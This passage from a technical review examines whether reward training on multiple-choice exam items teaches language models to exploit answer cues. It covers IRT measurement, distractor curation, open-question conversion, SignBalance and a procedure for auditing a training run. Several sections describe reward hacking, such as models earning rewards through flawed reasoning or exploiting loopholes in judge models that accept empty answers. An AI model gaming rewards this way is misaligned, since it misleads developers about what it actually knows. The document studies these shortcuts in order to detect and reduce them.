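Accuracy on the cued items rises by 19 points. The gain in ability explains 9 of them, and the other 10 would be evidence that the model uses the cues more than before. The final score corresponds to a *c* of about 0.50 for this model, compared with 0.35 for the panel. With 1,000 items in each set, the margin of error on the 10 points would be about 6 points, even if the panel had measured the items perfectly.

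Subtracting the gain on clean items from the gain on cued items gives almost the same answer here, 9 points. IRT becomes useful when the two sets differ in difficulty. With *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.25, the same rise in ability adds 14 points to accuracy on easy items (*b* = −0.75) but only 2 points on hard items (*b* = 1.5). If the cued items were the easy ones, subtraction would make ordinary learning look like test-wiseness.

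The meaning of the difference depends on the choice of anchors. With clean multiple-choice items as anchors, any general improvement in eliminating options or giving letters raises the ability estimate, so the remaining difference is mostly the effect of the particular cues. Open-answer items would measure ability without help from options, so the difference would also include partial knowledge, better elimination and anything the model had learned about the multiple-choice format. Using both kinds of anchor would show how much of the gain depends on options in general and how much on the cues.

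A difference could still have another cause. For example, the cued items might cover topics that came up more often in training. The safest comparison therefore uses three versions of the same items, with the cue pointing to the key, removed, or pointing to a distractor, much as Li and colleagues did with image ratings. Extra knowledge of the topics would make the distractor version easier, not harder.

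### Few respondents and many abilities

Exam boards often calibrate items on thousands of people, but a typical study of language models has only tens or hundreds of them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce noise but does not create new respondents. Many models also share training text or descend from the same base model. Land and Bikel left out models whose answers were too similar and still warn that their 114 models amount to fewer independent ones. With only 29 models, the share of true errors among their 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 90%, and with 7 it fell to 71%.

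Option probabilities can partly make up for a small panel, and Fei and colleagues got useful item estimates from only five models. However, they judged usefulness by how well the estimates predicted right and wrong answers, which doesn't show that *c* is accurate. The proposed design depends less on *c* if the cued and clean versions of an item share the same content, but it needs several training runs.

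The usual formula also assumes that one ability explains all the answers. Takayama and Shimizu found that a single dimension explained 64% of the variation among models in MMLU's high school psychology questions, but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high school mathematics. Training on medical items may raise a model's ability in medicine and leave its knowledge of law unchanged, so anchors from law would make every medical item look suspiciously easy. The anchors should come from the same subject as the cued items, and preferably from the same topics. All the answers should come from the same testing procedure, because Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in ability between two leaderboards that test models differently.

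Another solution is to estimate test-wiseness as a second ability that counts only on cued items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls a model compensatory when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, a test-taker who has never heard of felodipine might still answer correctly by noticing that B is the longest option. But estimating a second ability takes more data. Luo, Wu and colleagues got unstable estimates when they tried to fit several abilities at once to their 71 models' answers to 1,100 items. They instead fitted each medical topic separately, after dropping 455 items that didn't fit a single ability well.

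### When every item shares the cue

The hardest case is an exam on which the same cue helps equally on every item. Suppose that skill with the cue has the same effect as raising ability by *t*. The exponent in the formula then contains

> a((θ + t) − b)

and the answers reveal only the sum θ + *t*. A model with an ability of −1 and a *t* of 0.5 gives the same pattern of answers as a model with an ability of −0.5 that never uses the cue. Person-fit statistics find nothing odd, no item shows DIF, and a larger panel doesn't help. The program reports the whole sum as ability.

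*Position* (2025) points out more generally that the chosen formula defines ability (θ) in IRT, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities. The calculation doesn't guarantee that θ measures knowledge of pharmacology rather than skill at pharmacology exams.

The same problem can affect the anchors. Researchers might call items clean because the option lengths are even, without noticing that the correct answers are still more common in ordinary text than the distractors. Zotos and colleagues found this cue in several sets of exam items. If training taught the model to use it on both the anchors and the cued items, the model's estimated ability would rise and the cued items would show no unexplained gain. Open-answer anchors avoid this because they give the model no options to compare.

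## Which changes to the items or the reward help?

Developers can also make cues less useful before training begins. In the two-route calculation, the reward trains a model to follow a cue when doing so gives the right letter more often than working from the question. Stronger distractors make cues fail more often, open questions remove the options, and a different reward can change how much a lucky guess counts. Controlled training experiments have tested only a few of these measures.

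### Iterative distractor curation

Guo and colleagues found that very weak distractors make poor training items, and they designed a procedure to replace them, called iterative distractor curation. It keeps each item's stem and key. One language model, the generator, writes new distractors. The target model, which later trains on the items, shows whether they work by answering:

1. The target model answers the item several times, giving only a letter. A distractor's strength is its share of the wrong answers.
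2. The procedure drops every distractor that the target model never chose.
3. The generator writes candidates to fill the gaps, and a language model rejects any candidate that means the same as the key. The target model answers again, and the candidates it chose at least once stay.
4. Once the item has enough working distractors, the generator writes a rival to the weakest one. The rival takes its place only if it proves stronger.
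5. After seven rounds, the procedure keeps the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the target model got right least often.

Suppose a target model answers the grapefruit item eight times, picking B five times and C three times. C has a strength of 1, while A and D have a strength of 0 and drop out. The generator might then write "In most people, it blocks a protein in the kidneys that would otherwise carry much of each dose into the urine". This option is as long and as qualified as the key, so looking for detail no longer separates the two, but remembering the gut enzyme still does.

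Guo and colleagues trained two models on MedQA items in several forms and averaged their accuracy over five medical tests:

| Training items | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original items | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every item | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable items dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
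| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of just over 3 points are the difference between training on curated items and not training. Training on curated items instead of the original ones added 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 2.45 for Llama. Three repeat runs with curated items gave almost the same averages, so those scores are stable. The repeat runs on the original items are harder to interpret. Their averages, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the table, so these runs may have repeated the wrong baseline.

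The gain was smaller in a larger model. Qwen2.5 14B averaged 53.9% after training on the original items and 54.8–55.3% after training on curated ones, depending on the generator. On law questions, curation raised its score from 68.3% to 71.1%, but that is only about three more right answers on a test of about 100 questions.

Seven rounds of curation took about an hour and a half, compared with 18–20 hours for training. Curation also doesn't need a stronger model, since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did about as well when they wrote their own distractors.

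Four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours the copies that trained with options. The fifth, PubMedQA, has yes-no-maybe questions. Llama scored slightly lower on it after curation (77.6%) than after any of the three conversions to open questions (78.3–78.8%), while Qwen2 scored slightly higher after curation. None of the tests asked for a free-form answer, so the comparison can't show which kind of training adds more knowledge.

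### Does curation remove spurious rewards and cues?

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards in 200 pairs of responses to MedQA items, using the same checks as in their option-count experiment. The rate fell from 26% on the original items to 11% on the curated ones.

Part of this fall comes from models getting fewer curated items right. The rate is the share of all responses that earn a spurious reward, so it falls when models earn fewer rewards of every kind. If 60% of responses were right before curation, 43% of those right answers had flawed reasoning. Accuracy would have to drop to about 25% after curation for that share to stay the same, so the reward probably did become more accurate.

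Curation should also counter whatever cue the target model currently uses. If the model prefers long options, a long distractor will fool it, so curation will count that distractor as strong and keep it. Training then penalizes the preference for length. But nothing in the procedure prevents overcorrection. The statistics lecturer who lengthened his distractors ended up with an exam on which the longest option was almost always wrong, and a model could learn that pattern just as easily.

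The generator can also introduce a new cue, because exam authors wrote the keys of the curated items and a language model wrote many of the distractors. HellaSwag also mixes human-written keys with model-written distractors, and Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that found 87% of its keys from the options alone. A choices-only test would show whether the curated items have the same problem, but Guo and colleagues don't report one.

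The check for duplicate keys is also narrow. Among 5,000 items, it caught candidates equivalent to the key in 222, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". However, the judging model is instructed to reject a candidate only if its meaning is identical to the key's. On the grapefruit item, "It slows the breakdown of the drug" is true but less specific than the key, so it would pass the check. A model that chose it would get no reward for a defensible answer.

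The generator may miss such mistakes. In the paper's main example, a patient has a raised oxygen level in the artery to the lungs after a heart attack, which points to a hole between the ventricles. But the generator attributed the murmur in the key to a leaking mitral valve. Its distractors still led the target model to wrong answers, but a generator that misinterprets the key is unreliable at checking whether its distractors are wrong.

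### Converting items into open questions

Three developers of larger models kept multiple-choice items out of their reward training. Moonshot AI's Kimi team explains in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that even hard problems can have easily guessed answers, so flawed reasoning can earn a reward. The team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It then had a model guess the answer to each remaining question eight times without reasoning, and removed the question if any guess was right.

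According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's team instead turned multiple-choice items into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing. The model trained on about 100,000 science and mathematics problems. The team also changed some mathematics problems so that the answers were whole numbers, which are easier to mark but also easier to guess. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "2" would be right on 2.7% of the problems in the MATH training set.

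*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed conversion, for a 32-billion-parameter finance model. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each exam item as an open question, and often built several from one item, each around a different option. The team then kept the 32,000 questions that were clear, solvable and complete and had an answer that a program or model could check.

FEVO's results suggest that training on open questions can raise multiple-choice scores. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B with rewards for answering open questions, without FEVO's other training stages. Its score on CFLUE, a set of Chinese finance exams, rose from 78.0% to 82.6%. The training questions had no answer options, so the model can't have learned to exploit options from them. But its score on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% to 74.8%, and the team didn't train a copy on the original multiple-choice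 items for comparison.

### What conversion costs

Many items make no sense without their options. *Med-R³* (2025), which trains medical models, instructs a language model to accept an item for conversion only if it has a single best answer, is unambiguous and doesn't ask for the "least likely" option. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) alters only 68% of its more than 38,000 exam questions, even though its alterations include several alternatives to full conversion, such as a "none of the answers is correct" option. Dropping unsuitable items changes what the training covers, because questions that ask for a comparison are dropped first.

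Other items can be converted, but removing the options changes their meaning. In the Med-RLVR item about a bladder infection, the keyed answer is nitrofurantoin. Without the options, fosfomycin would also be a reasonable answer, but a grader that compares responses with the key would reject it, and the model would learn to avoid a medically correct answer.

Open answers usually need a judge model, because a program can't recognize every wording. ByteDance's team compared two judges on 456 difficult cases, chosen because the simpler judge handled them inconsistently. The simpler judge was right on 82.7%, and a judge that reasoned first was right on 99.3%. The team warns that a model in training can find loopholes in the simpler judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that some judge models accept answers with no content at all. If multiple-choice items are converted to open answers,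 a model can therefore learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge instead of cues in the options, though answer matching with a strong model reduces the risk.

Open questions don't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer gives the same credit to a full derivation and to a guess that the model then verified. It suggests penalizing the method as well as the result, but this is a conjecture that it doesn't test in a training experiment.

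### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues left the items alone and changed the advantage formula. They object to the large advantage that GRPO gives a rare right rollout, which may be a lucky guess. Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every right rollout the same advantage and sets the penalty for wrong ones so that each group still sums to zero:

> advantage of each right rollout = 1
>
> advantage of each wrong rollout = −n₊/n₋

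SignBalance multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(n₊/n₋). Every rollout in a group gets the same multiplier, so SignBalance changes how much each item counts but not how credit is divided between guesses and reasoning within an item.

| Right rollouts out of 16 | Right rollout | Wrong rollout | Multiplier relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
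| 12 | +1 | −3 | 1.73 |
| 15 | +1 | −15 | 3.87 |

SignBalance gives more weight to items with high success rates. This makes sense as a way to reduce noise, because items that the model mostly fails produce many lucky guesses. It is less promising against cues, because a useful cue raises the success rate on the items that contain it, which gives those items more weight. In the earlier example with one habit for all items, GRPO favoured the cue once about 68% of the items contained it. Under SignBalance, that threshold falls to about 61%.

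The mathematics experiments don't test this, because the training problems had no answer options. Wang and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on eight benchmarks. It averaged 34.2% after GRPO and 36.6% after SignBalance. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests, such as AQuA (29.5% to 35.4%) and SAT mathematics (65.6% to 71.9%), while its MATH-500 score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

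Several details weaken the result. The SAT gain is about four questions. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, averaged 36.3% and did better than SignBalance on AQuA. The reported scores also come from the checkpoint with the best test average in each run, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. In a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%, mostly on open questions. SignBalance may be a slightly better training method for small models, but nobody has shown that it makes them less test-wise.

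### Cheaper measures

Most other proposals need only a small change to the items or the reward:

| Measure | Evidence from reward training | What it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| More options | Tested, with mixed results | Cues that single out the key |
| Shuffled options | In use, but not tested separately | Every cue except position |
| "None of the above" | In use, but not tested separately | Cues on items that keep their key |
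| Penalty for wrong letters | Tested, with a slight decline | Cues that are usually right |
| Dropping items solved without the stem | In use only as a related filter for open questions | Cues that need the stem |
| Same answer after shuffling | Tested on models that take images | Cues in the text of the options |
| Same answer with and without options | No known test | Errors by the judge |

Guo and colleagues expanded four-option training items to ten by having each model write six more distractors. Training on the expanded items raised Qwen2's score on a ten-option test from 48.6% to 50.6% and Llama's from 56.2% to 56.7%. Some of that small gain probably came from training on items with the same number of options as the test. If the correct answer is the only hedged option, a model can still use the hedging to pick it out after six unhedged distractors are added.

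Reshuffling the options during training, as in WildSci, addresses only shortcuts based on option letters and positions. Comparing a finished model's accuracy before and after shuffling can understate how much the order affects its answers, because some answers may become right while others become wrong. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) found that shuffling four options changed the average accuracy of its medical models by less than a percentage point. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which counted changes in individual answers, shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3 8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the models had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively.

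Replacing a random option with **"None of the above"**, as WiCkeD does, keeps a model from learning to always choose or always ignore that option, but most items still list the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Med-RLVR on items that included "None of the above", and their model still began to name its answer before reasoning.

Penalizing wrong answers changes nothing in standard GRPO if every response is either right or wrong. The algorithm rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of 2 and −1.5 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Zhang and colleagues used PPO, where the size of the gap between the two rewards can matter, and accuracy fell slightly when they penalized wrong answers.

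A penalty could do more if the model could also abstain for a reward of 0. With 1 point for a right letter and −1 for a wrong one, answering gains points on average only if the model is right more than half the time, so blind guessing would lose points. But the expected reward would still depend on how often a method succeeds, whether or not it uses knowledge. A model following a cue that is right 55% of the time would gain points, while a model that had used real knowledge to rule out one option of four would do better to abstain.

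One possible change is to drop items that a model can solve without the stem. Kimi's filter, which drops an item if any of eight guesses is right, would remove most multiple-choice items, because eight blind guesses usually include the right letter. Dropping only the items where most of the eight guesses are right wouldn't fix this. A model that always picks the same option on a given item will be right all eight times on about a quarter of four-option items, even if its preference is unrelated to the right answer.

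A strict filter can also reverse a cue. Suppose a model that isn't shown the stem always picks the longest option, and the developers drop every item it gets right. In the remaining items, the longest option is always wrong. Removing only enough items to make the cue useless is safer. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA pairs in a similar way, but they tested this in supervised training, not RLVR.

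*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that rewarding only the answer made models more likely to reason toward one option and then choose another. A reward that also ranked the responses in each group cut such mismatches on multiple-choice items to 3.1%, from 5.9% before training. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) targets the same fault by feeding a model's reasoning back to it with the options in a new order and rewarding it for reaching the same answer. But a model that picks an option because it is the most detailed reaches the same answer in any order, so both methods can reward a consistent use of cues.

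The way a consistency reward pairs answers also affects how much it rewards guessing. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) calculates the average reward for random guessing when the reward is for agreement between answers to two versions of a yes-or-no question. If the algorithm pairs the answers at random, the average is 1/2. If it pairs them so that they agree as little as possible, the average is about 1/√(πK), where K is the number of answers to each version, or about 0.14 when K is 16.

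A stricter rule would reward the model only when it picks the right letter and also answers correctly without the options. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) shows how many rewards this might withhold. Across five commercial models answering matched questions about audio recordings, 19% of cases were right only in multiple-choice form and 6% only in open form. Another 39% got partial marks for the open answer. The rule would stop rewarding most answers that rely on cues or lucky guesses, but it would also withhold rewards for partial knowledge. It requires a reliable judge and items that can be asked without options, so it takes at least as many resources as training on open questions alone.

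### Checking a training run

The following procedure combines these measures with the tests from earlier sections. No team has yet tried all of it together.

1. **Audit the training items.** Count how often simple rules find the key, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares most words with the stem. Train a small model on the options alone and compare its score on new items with chance.
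2. **Balance the cues.** Rewrite or remove items until each rule works about as often as guessing, and not less often. Shuffle the options on every pass. If a model writes new distractors, repeat the audit and have someone who knows the subject check a sample for second right answers.
3. **Prepare the test.** Write three versions of each new item, with the cue pointing to the key, removed, or pointing to a distractor. Add an open version where the stem allows it. Credit right answers in the wrong layout.
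4. **Train several copies.** Use the original items for some, the changed items for others and random rewards for a third set, with at least three runs of each. Choose checkpoints on separate items, not on the test.
5. **Read rollouts during training.** Among right answers, track the share with flawed reasoning and the share that name the letter first. If a judge model gives the rewards, send it empty and irrelevant answers from time to time.
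6. **Compare each copy with the untrained model.** The table lists the main patterns and what to change.

| Result after training | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on all three versions and on open questions | Better recall or reasoning, or new facts | Test single facts and multi-step questions separately |
| Gain when the cue points to the key, loss when it points to a distractor | The model relies more on that cue | Rebalance the cue and train again |
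| Similar gains on all three versions, none on open questions | Better elimination or partial knowledge | Strengthen the distractors or add open questions |
| Similar gains with random rewards | Format or habits the model already had | Don't credit the answer key with the gain |
| Higher accuracy, but more right answers with flawed reasoning | The reward is paying for shortcuts | Read those rollouts to find the shortcut |
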